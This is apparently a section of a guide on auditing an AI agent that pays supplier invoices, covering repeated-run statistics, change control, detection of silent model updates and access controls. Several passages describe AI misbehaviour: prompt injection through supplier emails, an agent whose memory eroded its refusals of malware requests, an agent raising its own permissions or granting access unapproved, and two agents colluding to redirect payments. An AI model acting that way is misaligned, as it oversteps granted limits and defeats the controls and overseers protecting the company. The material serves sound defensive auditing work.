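The tests described so far examine payments the agent actually made, each of which it decided once. An auditor can also run the agent on test invoices in a separate environment, where tests are easy to repeat. Running 60 invoices five times each is not equivalent to testing 300 different invoices.

The five runs on one invoice are not independent, because an invoice that confuses the agent once will probably confuse it again. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. At 0, a repeat run gives as much information as a new invoice. At 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run and adds nothing. The design effect converts the correlation into a correction:

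design effect = 1 + (runs per invoice − 1) × ρ.

With five runs and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 300 runs therefore provide as much information as about 71 independent tests (300 / 4.2).

McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the American accountancy institute's sampling guide, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.0 percent after 300 tests with no deviations. With 71 tests, the limit is about 4.1 percent. For 40,000 invoices, the auditor could rule out more than 1,640 errors after 71 tests and more than 400 after 300.

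A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for this kind of work. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven openly available models judge whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, a task similar to matching an invoice to an order. Each model judged each item ten times. On the main set of questions, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repeats add little, because repeated runs on one item are never worth more than 1/ρ independent runs. At 0.8, a thousand runs on each of the 60 invoices would together be worth fewer than 75 independent tests.

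For the same reason, running the agent several times and taking the majority answer may be a weak control. In Zhang and Martinez's simulation, a single judgment was right about 86 percent of the time. Taking the majority of ten judgments raised that to 99.6 percent when their errors were independent, but brought no improvement when the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

Harder tasks can give lower correlations. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a web-research benchmark. The lowest was for GPT-4o, now an old model, on the hardest questions. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs would give only as much information as about 136 independent tests.

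Mustahsan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed number of runs between new questions and repeats. The uncertainty in the average has one part that shrinks only with more questions and another that depends only on the total number of runs. With 400 runs, and five times as much variation between questions as between repeats, 100 questions run four times each give a 68 percent smaller standard error than ten questions run 40 times each. They recommend adding new questions until none are left, and only then adding repeats.

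That rule assumes every run takes the same effort. Often most of an auditor's work is finding the right answer for a new invoice, which may take 15 minutes of reading emails, while repeating a run takes almost no work. Running each of 60 invoices five times therefore gives the auditor the equivalent of 71 tests instead of 60 for little extra effort, as long as nobody counts the 300 runs as 300 separate tests.

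Repeating a test also helps once the auditor has found a mistake. If the agent pays the same unjustified surcharge in all five runs, the auditor should look for every similar invoice. If it pays in only one of the five, chance played a part, and other mistakes may be on invoices that look nothing like this one.

Comparing two set-ups of an agent, such as before and after a change of instructions, also requires repeated runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how many runs each set-up needs for its average score to reach a reliability threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard formula gives four runs if half of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the set-ups, and 16 if a fifth does.

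### Success on every attempt

AI researchers use a measure called pass^k for the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass^k is p multiplied by itself k times. Take a haulier that sends much the same invoice every month:

| Success rate on one invoice | All 5 attempts right | All 12 months right |
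|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 28% |
| 95% | 77% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

An agent that is right 95 percent of the time therefore has only slightly better than an even chance of making no mistakes on this haulier during the year. The zero-deviation formula uses the same multiplication, but for different invoices rather than repeated attempts at one.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, it is 99.999 percent over five attempts. Pass@k is a fair measure for an agent that writes computer code, if someone can run five versions and keep the one that works, but it is wrong for payments because a company cannot make five payments and keep only the correct one. Rabanser and colleagues found that pass@k and pass^k diverge in practice, because agents that can solve a task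 often do not solve it on every attempt.

The auditor has to calculate pass^k for each invoice and then average the results. Two agents may both be right 90 percent of the time, even though one always fails on the same tenth of invoices and the other has a 10 percent chance of failing on any invoice. With five attempts per invoice, the first agent's average pass^k is 90 percent and the second's is 59 percent. Yet both get about 4,000 of the 40,000 invoices wrong, so a high pass^k cannot replace an estimate of the failure rate.

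### Checking every payment

The usual reason for sampling, given by the British audit regulator, the FRC, is that testing every item or every occurrence of a control is often impractical. Software has weakened that reason. According to GAO's FISCAM, automated audit tools can test every item in a population where the data are in a suitable form.

The auditor can check most of the agent's work by running the four conditions of the coded rule over all 40,000 payments. If 37,000 payments meet all four, the auditor has re-performed the match on every one of them and doesn't need to estimate a failure rate for those payments. This works because the check is easy to run and does not depend on the agent. Parallel simulation, one of the tools GAO lists, would be less suitable. It processes the live data again with an identical copy of the company's software, and a copy of the agent could disagree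 with the original by chance or agree with it because both make the same mistake.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, distinguishes sampling risk, which arises because the auditor looks at only some of the items, from nonsampling risk, which covers all other audit risk. Checking every item removes only sampling risk. An auditor who checks all 40,000 payments against purchase orders will still miss a fraud in which somebody also forged the order.

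The 3,000 exceptions have no such check. Somebody has to read the correspondence, and perhaps phone the buyer, to find out whether the buyer agreed to a surcharge. At 15 minutes each, checking all 3,000 would take 750 hours, a sample of 299 about 75 hours, and a sample of 59 about 15 hours. Waiting for complaints would not help much, since suppliers rarely complain about being overpaid. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats late or missing correct answers as a normal condition of auditing deployed AI, and proposes that auditors monitor the risk that a system breaks its requirements instead of relying on definite results.

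A second AI model could review all 3,000 exceptions at little cost. How far to trust it depends on what it has to compare them with. When Zhang and Martinez gave their models a reference answer, the rate of wrongly accepted answers and the rate of wrongly rejected ones added up to between 9 and 18 percent for the five largest models. On a harder set of questions without a reference, none of the seven models accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones. These were fairly small models, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, and the best current ones would probably do much better. Still, a surcharge with no written agreement on file is a case without a reference. (A reviewing model may also share the agent's blind spots, which a later section takes up.)

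The second model is safer to use for choosing which exceptions to examine. The auditor can examine the exceptions on which the second model and the agent disagree, and draw a separate random sample from the rest. The random sample is necessary because, according to GAO's manual, an auditor cannot project results from hand-picked items to the whole population.

### Rare, severe failures

Attribute sampling counts a 20-euro overpayment and a 9,000-euro payment to a fraudster as one deviation each, so it can make the more costly of two agents look better. If a company processes 40,000 invoices a year, an agent that gets 1 percent wrong and loses 20 euros each time costs it 8,000 euros a year, while one that gets only 0.1 percent wrong but loses 5,000 euros each time costs it 200,000.

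Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still get a good average. They instead set a separate, hard constraint that safety must not decline, as designers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

Larger samples soon become impractical. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 40,000 invoices, the auditor would need to test about 120,000 invoices without finding a failure. The company takes three years to process that many.

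Targeted tests can find severe failures sooner. The auditor might write 59 emails that each ask the agent, in different words, to send a supplier's payments to a new bank account. If the agent refuses every time, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it would comply with fewer than 5 percent of emails like these. But a fraudster chooses the wording and can keep trying. A fraudster who sends 100 different emails to an agent that complies with one such email in 100 has a 63 percent chance of success.

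A fixed list of approved bank accounts works better against failures of this kind, because it blocks payments to other accounts no matter how often the fraudster writes. Auditors can then use sampling for the frequent, smaller errors it can measure.

### Several tolerances instead of pass or fail

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) maintains the framework that most American companies use for internal control. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) suggests that, because generative AI is probabilistic, "the very definition of a 'control failure' may need to evolve". COSO expects organisations to rely less on a single pass-or-fail indicator and more on a set of tolerances. These might cover accuracy, data leakage, bias, cybersecurity, how well the company can explain the system's outputs and how fast the model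 changes.

Part of this is not new. An auditor who accepts one deviation in 78 is already applying a tolerance, and nobody expects a clerk to be perfect. What COSO adds is the idea of several limits at once, including some that are not failure rates at all. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Measure | Tolerance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches on clean invoices | 0.1% | The coded rule, run on every payment |
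| Surcharges paid without the buyer's agreement | 5% | A random sample of surcharge payments |
| Payments to accounts not on the approved list | None | One test of the block in the bank interface |
| Model updates put to use without new tests | None | Records of updates and tests |

A list like this deals with rare, severe failures better than an overall failure rate does, as long as the system has to meet each tolerance separately.

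The main objection to tolerances is that they can excuse weak controls. Suppose the auditor finds three deviations in 45 invoices. The agent fails at a 5 percent tolerance because the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent. If management then decides that 15 percent is acceptable for an AI system, the agent passes, and the company has accepted up to 6,000 wrong invoices a year. Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum reliability thresholds for deployment, but they warn that people can game such metrics and use them to justify deploying an agent too early.

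Under GAO's sampling rules, the auditor fixes the tolerable error rate before seeing any results and may not enlarge the sample afterwards to make a failing control pass. If the result meets only the looser standard, the auditor relies less on the control and checks more payments directly. Under these rules, a company could still run an agent that gets 10 percent of surcharges wrong, but its auditor would have to check many more of the surcharge payments directly.

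Having several tolerances also makes it harder for a good agent to pass. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of six independent tests, it will pass all six only 53 percent of the time. Using a larger sample for each test is a better remedy than loosening the limits, which managers will want to do when they see a good agent fail. A larger sample makes a good agent more likely to pass without letting a worse one through.

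## Knowing whether the system has changed

An auditor who wants to rely on a test for the rest of the year has to know whether the system has changed since the test. For ordinary software, the auditor can find this out mostly by reading records, because a company with good change control documents every change.

### Change control for ordinary software

Suppose the purchasing department wants the coded matching rule to accept prices up to 3 percent above the order instead of 2 percent. A manager submits a request with the reason, and the head of accounts payable approves it. A programmer changes the setting in a test copy of the system. A colleague then checks that an invoice priced 2.5 percent above the order now passes, that one priced 3.5 percent above it still fails, and that the other three conditions work as before. Someone other than the programmer then moves the change into the live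 system. A ticket, a numbered record in the company's request software, holds the approvals and test results.

Having someone other than the programmer release code mainly protects against fraud. A programmer who could both write and release code could add a line that pays an invented supplier, then delete it a week later.

The auditor samples changes from the live system's log, because tickets cover only the changes that somebody reported. The auditor then finds the ticket for each change and compares names and dates. Approval and testing should come before release, and the programmer should not have approved or released their own work. The auditor also inspects the list of people who can release changes. Staff may document emergency repairs after making them, so the auditor checks that someone reviewed each repair within a few days.

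All of this, like benchmarking, depends on a complete log.

### What can change in an agent

An agent's behaviour can change in more ways than a program's, and many of them leave no ticket.

| Change | Example for the invoice agent | Would a change ticket exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Model update that the company chooses | The company moves to a newer version before the supplier retires the old one | Yes |
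| Model update behind the same name | The supplier alters the model or the servers that run it | No |
| Edited instructions | "Query surcharges above 5 percent" becomes "above 10 percent" | Only if the company controls the text like code |
| New tool | The agent gains the ability to edit suppliers' bank details | Usually, since IT staff have to connect it |
| Refreshed retrieval data | New price lists enter the collection of documents the agent searches | Rarely, since uploading documents is everyday work |
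| Accumulated memory | The agent notes that a haulier bills fuel separately | No, since the agent writes the note itself |
| Changed environment | A supplier starts billing quarterly instead of monthly | No, since nobody has touched the agent |

COSO describes a case like the one in the last row. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses based on the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. The team found the omission when it compared actual and expected figures at month-end. A change log would not have helped, because the change was in the supplier's billing.

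### Extending change control to the agent's parts

The obvious remedy is to manage more parts of the system the way companies manage software. COSO recommends treating models, their settings and document search indexes as configuration items, which means the company records their versions and approves changes to them. It also recommends giving prompts a version history, an approval process and a plan for restoring the previous version.

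The company first needs an inventory. COSO calls this an AI "bill of materials" and suggests that it hold enough information to support an investigation, including the model version, parameters, plug-ins and logs of prompts and outputs. For the invoice agent, the inventory might contain:

- the dated version of the model and its settings, such as temperature;
- the full text of the instructions;
- every tool, with the permissions the company has granted;
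- the date and contents of the document index;
- a nightly copy of the agent's memory.

The company can store a hash with each file. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different code. If the hash of the instructions in December matches the one from March, the text is the same on both dates. Someone could still have changed the instructions in June and reversed the change in July, so the auditor also needs the version history.

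This restores most of the usual evidence for instructions, tools and indexes, and lets the company attach tests to particular changes. In one of COSO's examples, a reconciliation agent posts entries by itself when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and a sample of postings afterwards.

For a hosted model, however, the inventory contains only a name that the supplier provides. The company can record that its agent calls a certain version, but it cannot compute a hash of a model on another company's servers. BDO separates change-management controls from model drift, which it treats as a business-process risk. An agent could therefore get steadily worse even if the company's change control is faultless.

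### Silent updates to hosted models

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent updates" for changes that materially affect a deployed system's behaviour and are not publicly disclosed. A supplier can make such a change without altering the model, for example by changing a safety filter, a hidden instruction or the rules that decide which server handles a request.

One study scored the public documentation of nine model suppliers. All nine offered model names with a date or other version marker, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. Eight kept public release notes, which covered launches and prices better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the supplier's safety evaluation. One person did the scoring,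 although a co-author checked the evidence afterwards.

General model names are the easier problem. DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A company that calls a general name has agreed to updates that have no change tickets, so an auditor should treat this as a weakness in the design of its change control. The company can avoid the planned updates by calling a dated version.

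Accidental changes can still happen. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Better evidence is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a customer can later check that the deployment is identical to the one it tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no other supplier or host in their sample that did this. Customers elsewhere have to infer from the model's answers whether it has changed.

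### Comparing two samples of answers

An auditor cannot just ask the same question twice and look for a difference, because an unchanged model also varies. The useful comparison is between the variation within each period and the difference between the periods. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind. Its baseline can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. For the model behind the invoice agent, it would work like this:

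1. On the day of the main audit test, the auditor sends 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each, at a temperature that allows the answers to vary.
2. Three months later, the auditor sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects ten more answers to each.
3. Software takes the answers to each prompt in pairs and measures their similarity, for example as the share of positions at which both contain the same fragment of text.
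4. It averages the similarity of pairs within the old sample, pairs within the new sample, and pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the samples is

   distance = old–old similarity + new–new similarity − 2 × old–new similarity.

5. To see how large a distance chance alone would produce, the software shuffles the answers between the two samples and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the model's answers have changed.

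Suppose the old answers agree with each other at 60 percent of positions and the new ones at 62 percent, but old answers agree with new ones at only 50 percent. The distance is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22. If the model had not changed, the three figures would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

The 5 percent threshold fixes the rate of false alarms, but not how often the test misses a real change. To measure that, Gao and colleagues altered open models in known ways, such as storing their numbers with fewer digits to save computing power (quantization). With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a change in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. They then compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, from nine suppliers, with the models Meta had published, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 gave detectably different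 answers.

The test did worse when Cai, Shi and colleagues later tried it on smaller models that a supplier might quantize without telling customers (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). It detected the substitution less than 20 percent of the time, and usually about 5 percent of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If the company runs it every week at the 5 percent threshold, an unchanged model has a 93 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. At 1 percent, the chance is still 41 percent. The company can repeat the test after every alarm and act only if the second result agrees, but this makes it more likely to miss a small change.

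### Cheaper tests and what they found

Newer methods get more information from each request. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which the model gives two possible first words nearly equal probability. At temperature zero, rounding differences decide which word appears, so an unchanged model may produce each about half the time. Even a slight change to the model can make it produce the same word every time. An unchanged model that was equally likely to produce either word would give ten identical answers in a row only once in 512 attempts.

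In laboratory tests, hourly monitoring with this method cost about $2.20 a year, while the closest version of Gao's test needed $67 to reach similar accuracy. A 23-day test of 53 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one supplier) found eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, showing that the host Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the rate of change may not hold for the leading models that a finance department would probably rent.

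Some suppliers also reveal the probabilities the model assigns to possible next fragments of text, which carry much more information than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. Of four suppliers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

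None of the 37 involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the monitoring of those endpoints added up to 6.9 years, and a supplier that made 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year would still have a 6 percent chance of showing none. Only 23 percent of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned the probabilities.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most practical test for current models, designed to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model. The auditor sends five prompts 50 times each, asking the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compares the counts with a stored reference. Models have persistent preferences when they choose "at random", so the pattern of their choices can identify them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6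 Sol and two other models, the verdict was right in more than 99.5 percent of cases on average, and each audit cost less than five cents. Those cases involved complete replacement by another model, which is easier to detect than a small update.

The same test also raises alarms when only the settings have changed. Adding a neutral instruction or shortening the output limit triggered it in up to 31 percent of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Larger changes, such as a new persona, triggered it in every audit of GPT-6 Sol. An auditor should therefore send the test prompts directly to the model, with fixed settings and without the agent's own instructions. Otherwise the auditor could mistake the company's changes to the instructions or settings for a supplier's update to the model.

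A fingerprint also doesn't show whether the agent handles invoices differently. An update to the model may change its favourite colour without affecting any payment decision, or make the agent more trusting of suppliers' emails without changing its colour preferences. A change in the fingerprint is a reason to test the agent on invoices, but auditors still need to sample its decisions regularly even if the fingerprint stays the same all year.

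Supplier contracts may also restrict such tests. Six of the nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products that could extend to it. A company that wants its auditor to run these tests should get the supplier's written permission.

### Drift without an update

Drift is an unintended change over time in a system's behaviour or accuracy. It can happen even when the agent itself stays the same. Suppose the agent mishandles 2 percent of exceptions from established suppliers and 10 percent of those from new ones. If new suppliers account for 5 percent of the exceptions, the overall error rate is 2.4 percent. If the company expands and new suppliers' share rises to 20 percent, the error rate becomes 3.6 percent.

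Tests with fixed prompts cannot detect a change in the invoices the agent receives. The auditor needs recent invoices and should compare their mix with the mix at the last test. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that evaluation before deployment is not enough, partly because data shifts and people adapt their behaviour to a system's output. For example, suppliers who notice that the agent never questions a fuel surcharge may start adding one.

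### Memory that changes behaviour

Stored memory can change an agent's behavior substantially while the model stays fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that keeps records of its earlier work and draws on them in later tasks. The agent was given 160 requests to write malicious software, before and after it had accumulated such records. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, was the same throughout.

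The paper also describes a customer-service agent that gave refunds to customers who had not asked for them, after its memory linked refunds with high ratings. This case is closer to the invoice agent's work. If the invoice agent's notes show that paying surcharges ends the correspondence quickly, it may start paying them more readily. The experiment used one coding agent and a model from 2025, so its figures do not predict how far an invoice agent would shift, but they do show that an auditor cannot dismiss memory as a minor setting.

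A nightly copy of the memory shows what changed and when, but by then the agent may have used the new notes on hundreds of invoices. The company could hold new notes back until a person approves them, which works if the agent writes a few dozen a month. The auditor can measure the memory's effect by running the same test invoices once with the memory empty and once with today's notes. Any difference larger than run-to-run variation comes from the notes.

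### Approving changes in advance

Some systems are supposed to change, and if every improvement needed a full new assessment, their makers would either stop improving them or stop reporting the improvements. European and American regulators therefore let makers describe certain changes beforehand.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a documented check against the law's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes into use. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

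A change outside the description requires a new assessment only if it is a substantial modification, which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Somebody therefore has to notice the change and judge its effect, which is difficult if a supplier made it on its own server without announcing it.

American rules for medical devices are more detailed. In 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In its guidance for AI software, the FDA asks for three documents. The first lists the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and states the performance the new version has to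 reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications and how the protocol deals with those risks.

The plan for software that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version detects at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer can release a version that passes this test without another application, but the plan does not cover the release of one that fails. A change that the plan does not mention, such as detecting tumours, falls under the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

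The FDA reviews the plan before the device reaches patients. Under the AI Act, however, providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an outsider may never have reviewed the list of planned changes. An auditor should give such a plan less weight until they have read it and checked whether its limits are specific enough to tell when a change exceeds them.

An agent that only pays supplier invoices would not normally fall under either regime, but the company can apply the same idea to the agent's memory. The plan could allow notes about a supplier's billing habits and forbid notes that change a bank account or waive a price check. It could also require the company to test the agent monthly and restore the last approved copy of the memory if the agent fails. The auditor would then check whether the changes stayed within the plan, instead of looking for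 a ticket for every note. The plan cannot cover a silent model update, because the company would have to describe the update in advance.

### The invoice agent after a model update

Suppose the supplier announces in September that it will retire the agent's model at the end of October. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for this situation. The company writes down in advance what behaviour it requires, groups its tests by type of risk, and blocks the new model if it fails in any group.

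The company could use 312 past invoices for which it already knows the right decision, 78 of each difficult type. By GAO's table for a 5 percent tolerable rate at 90 percent confidence, the agent may get one of each 78 wrong. The results might look like this:

| Type of invoice | Errors by the old model | Errors by the new model | New model passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharges | 1 of 78 | 0 of 78 | Yes |
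| Foreign currencies | 1 of 78 | 0 of 78 | Yes |
| New suppliers | 1 of 78 | 0 of 78 | Yes |
| Credit notes | 1 of 78 | 4 of 78 | No |
| All types | 4 of 312 | 4 of 312 | |

The overall error rate is identical, so a single score would show no change. The new model is at least as good on three types but fails on credit notes. The company can send credit notes to a clerk, switch to the new model for everything else, and retest after rewriting the instructions. It should also replace some of the 312 invoices each time it retests, or its staff may end up adjusting the instructions to suit those invoices.

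Chishti and colleagues tested their procedure on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts and found that problems were concentrated in tasks requiring a strict data format. The trial was small and partly manual. In one case, a model's database code passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the supplier's systems, but with three to five runs per prompt, variation between runs is an equally good explanation.

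Suppose instead that the supplier changes the model without notice. A weekly fingerprint test finds no change on 5 October but detects one on 12 October, and a repeat test gives the same result. There is no ticket, so the company first checks its own records for a change in settings, then asks the supplier, and runs the 312 invoices without waiting for a reply. Until the results are in, the company can lower the agent's payment limit from 10,000 to 1,000 euros. If the agent fails on credit notes, staff recheck all the credit notes it has processed since 5 October.

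How much work that is depends on how often the fingerprint test runs. If it runs weekly and catches the change at once, about 770 invoices could have gone through the altered agent. If it runs monthly, about 3,300 could have. COSO describes a team whose quarterly monitoring found that a supplier's update had made its contract-reading tool less accurate. The team went back to the previous version within 24 hours, but with quarterly checks the fault could have been in place for up to three months.

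The company can also go back to the old version only while it is still available. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the company needs a second model that has already passed the same tests, or enough clerks to handle the exceptions.

Because the exact date of the change is unknown, the invoices from 5 to 12 October belong with the later version, where any new fault would be, when the auditor samples the two versions separately for the year's audit. If the company has run no such tests all year and its log shows no changes, the auditor knows only that the company itself made none. A sample of decisions from close to the year-end is then the most direct evidence of how the agent works at that date.

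## Who may act and who approves

If someone gives the invoice agent a tool for editing suppliers' bank details, the agent may still pass every test of its invoice matching, but it can now send a supplier's money to the wrong account. To find weaknesses like this, auditors examine access controls, which determine what each user of a system can do, and approvals, which block an action until a second person agrees to it.

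### How an access audit works

The auditor first exports the list of accounts and permissions from the accounting system itself, because a list the IT department keeps by hand may be incomplete.

Each account should belong to one person. If three clerks share a login, nobody can tell which of them released a payment. Each person should also have only the permissions the job requires, a principle called least privilege. The auditor compares permissions with job descriptions and asks, for example, why a clerk who enters invoices can change bank details.

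Employees accumulate permissions as they change roles, so many companies have managers review them every quarter. The auditor inspects these reviews and checks that IT removed the permissions managers rejected. The auditor also compares departure dates in the personnel records with the dates IT closed the accounts. If an account stayed open for three weeks after the employee left, the auditor looks for logins during that time.

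Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or system can both carry it out and approve it. The auditor lists pairs of permissions that nobody should hold together and searches for accounts that have both. Someone who can both add suppliers and pay them could invent a supplier and pay it.

### The same tests on an agent

The agent needs its own account, so that the auditor can tell its payments from a clerk's. It also needs a named owner, because the personnel department has no file on it and so nothing prompts IT to close its account when a project ends. ISACA proposes a documented registration process for agents, like the one for staff and for service accounts (accounts that software uses). The auditor can then use the register to run the leaver test, counting an agent as a leaver when the company retires or replaces it. The departure of an agent's owner should also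 prompt a review.

Least privilege is harder to define for an agent, because it chooses its own steps and nobody can list in advance every function it might need. Companies may be tempted to grant broad access so that the agent does not get stuck. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies write down both what an agent may do and what it may not. For the invoice agent, the first list might include reading orders and releasing payments up to the limit, and the second might include changing bank details, altering permissions and passing credentials to another agent. The auditor compares both lists with the actual settings, because an agent with read-only access to the supplier file under the policy can still change the file if its credential allows writing.

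Auditors accept that the coded rule both matches and pays invoices, despite the usual separation of duties, because the people who submit and approve invoices cannot rewrite the rule. The invoice agent also performs both tasks. For AI, COSO likewise recommends that whoever can configure the system should not also approve or review its output. Otherwise the head of accounts payable could add "accept all surcharges from this haulier" to the agent's instructions and then approve the payments.

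This division is never complete for an agent, because the model also reads text from outsiders. A supplier who writes that the buyer has agreed to a surcharge can influence the agent's decision without access to any settings. An attacker can do this deliberately by hiding instructions in an invoice or email, which is called prompt injection. The company should therefore withhold some permissions, such as editing bank details, from an agent that reads suppliers' emails, even if it might trust an experienced clerk with them.

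Splitting the work between two agents helps only if each can refuse the other. Hsu and colleagues point out that a group of agents can do things that none of them could do alone. Suppose one agent can edit suppliers' bank details and another can release payments, but neither can do both. Both accounts look properly restricted in the permission list, but if the first agent carries out any request from the second, the pair can redirect a payment and release it. The auditor can check this in a test environment by telling the payment agent to get a supplier's bank details changed and seeing whether the change goes through.

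### ISACA's three scenarios

Samanta's ISACA article describes three hypothetical cases in which an agent's actions defeat an access audit, with a different test failing in each.

In the first case, an agent tasked with improving a system's performance rewrites a configuration script and raises its own permissions for 30 minutes. Auditors later find a log entry describing the change as necessary to complete the task, but no ticket and no human approval. This fails the test of access authorisation, since only the agent approved the increase. A quarterly review would almost certainly miss it, because a permission list exported at a random moment in a 90-day quarter has about one chance in 4,300 of falling within those 30 minutes. The auditor therefore needs the record of permission changes as well as the list. The underlying weakness is easier to find, because the agent's account presumably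 had the right to change permissions, and that right would appear on the list every day.

In the second scenario, an agent adjusts computing capacity to match demand by starting hundreds of containers (small, isolated packages of running software), each with its own identity and a connection to internal systems. Nobody owns or reviews these identities, and they disappear before the company's access tools can register them. They pass the test of unique identity but fail periodic review and leave no record for the leaver test. Ordinary scaling software without AI can cause the same problem.

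Reviewing hundreds of identities that last a few minutes would be pointless, so the auditor can test the template that sets their permissions. The auditor can then use the creation log to check that every identity came from that template and traces back to an agent with an owner. The template needs thorough testing because, as Hsu and colleagues note, an overly broad one gives every agent built from it the same fault.

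In the third scenario, an agent that manages a knowledge system gives a new AI assistant read access after analysing the assistant's tasks. Separation of duties fails here because the same agent judged that the access was necessary and granted it. Automatic grants can be acceptable. Many companies' software gives every new accounts clerk a standard set of permissions, and auditors accept this because a person approved the set beforehand. The knowledge agent could work the same way by granting only the types of access on an approved list and sending every other request to the data's owner.

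### What a reviewer sees when an agent uses the accounting system

BDO distinguishes three routes by which an agent can reach an accounting system and asks auditors to establish whether the company's access reviews cover it. The agent may be a built-in feature of the accounting software. It may be an outside product that works through the same screens as the staff. Or it may be "headless", which means that it connects through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs. What appears on the access list varies between products, but these are typical cases:

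| Route | What the access list shows | What a reviewer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | Often no separate account, since the agent may use the permissions of whoever is logged in | That someone has switched the agent on, and for which users |
| User interface | An ordinary user account | That the user is software |
| API | A service account or token, often on a separate list | The whole agent, if the reviewer looks only at the list of people |

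The most confusing case is an agent that logs in through the user interface with a clerk's name and password, because the records show the agent's work as the clerk's. An auditor may notice that the account is active at three in the morning or enters invoices faster than anyone can type, but giving the agent a separate account is better than relying on such clues.

If an agent uses the API, the auditor should also repeat through the API any test that passed on the screens, because a warning message or waiting period may exist only on the screens. The PocketOS deletion, described below, shows how serious this difference can be.

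### Acting on someone else's behalf

Agents often act for a particular person, which complicates least privilege. Suppose a junior clerk who may only view invoices asks an agent to pay one for 8,000 euros. If the accounting system checks only the agent's permissions, the payment goes through and the clerk can in effect pay invoices. If the agent instead takes on the permissions of whoever makes the request, a request from the finance director lets it do anything the director can do.

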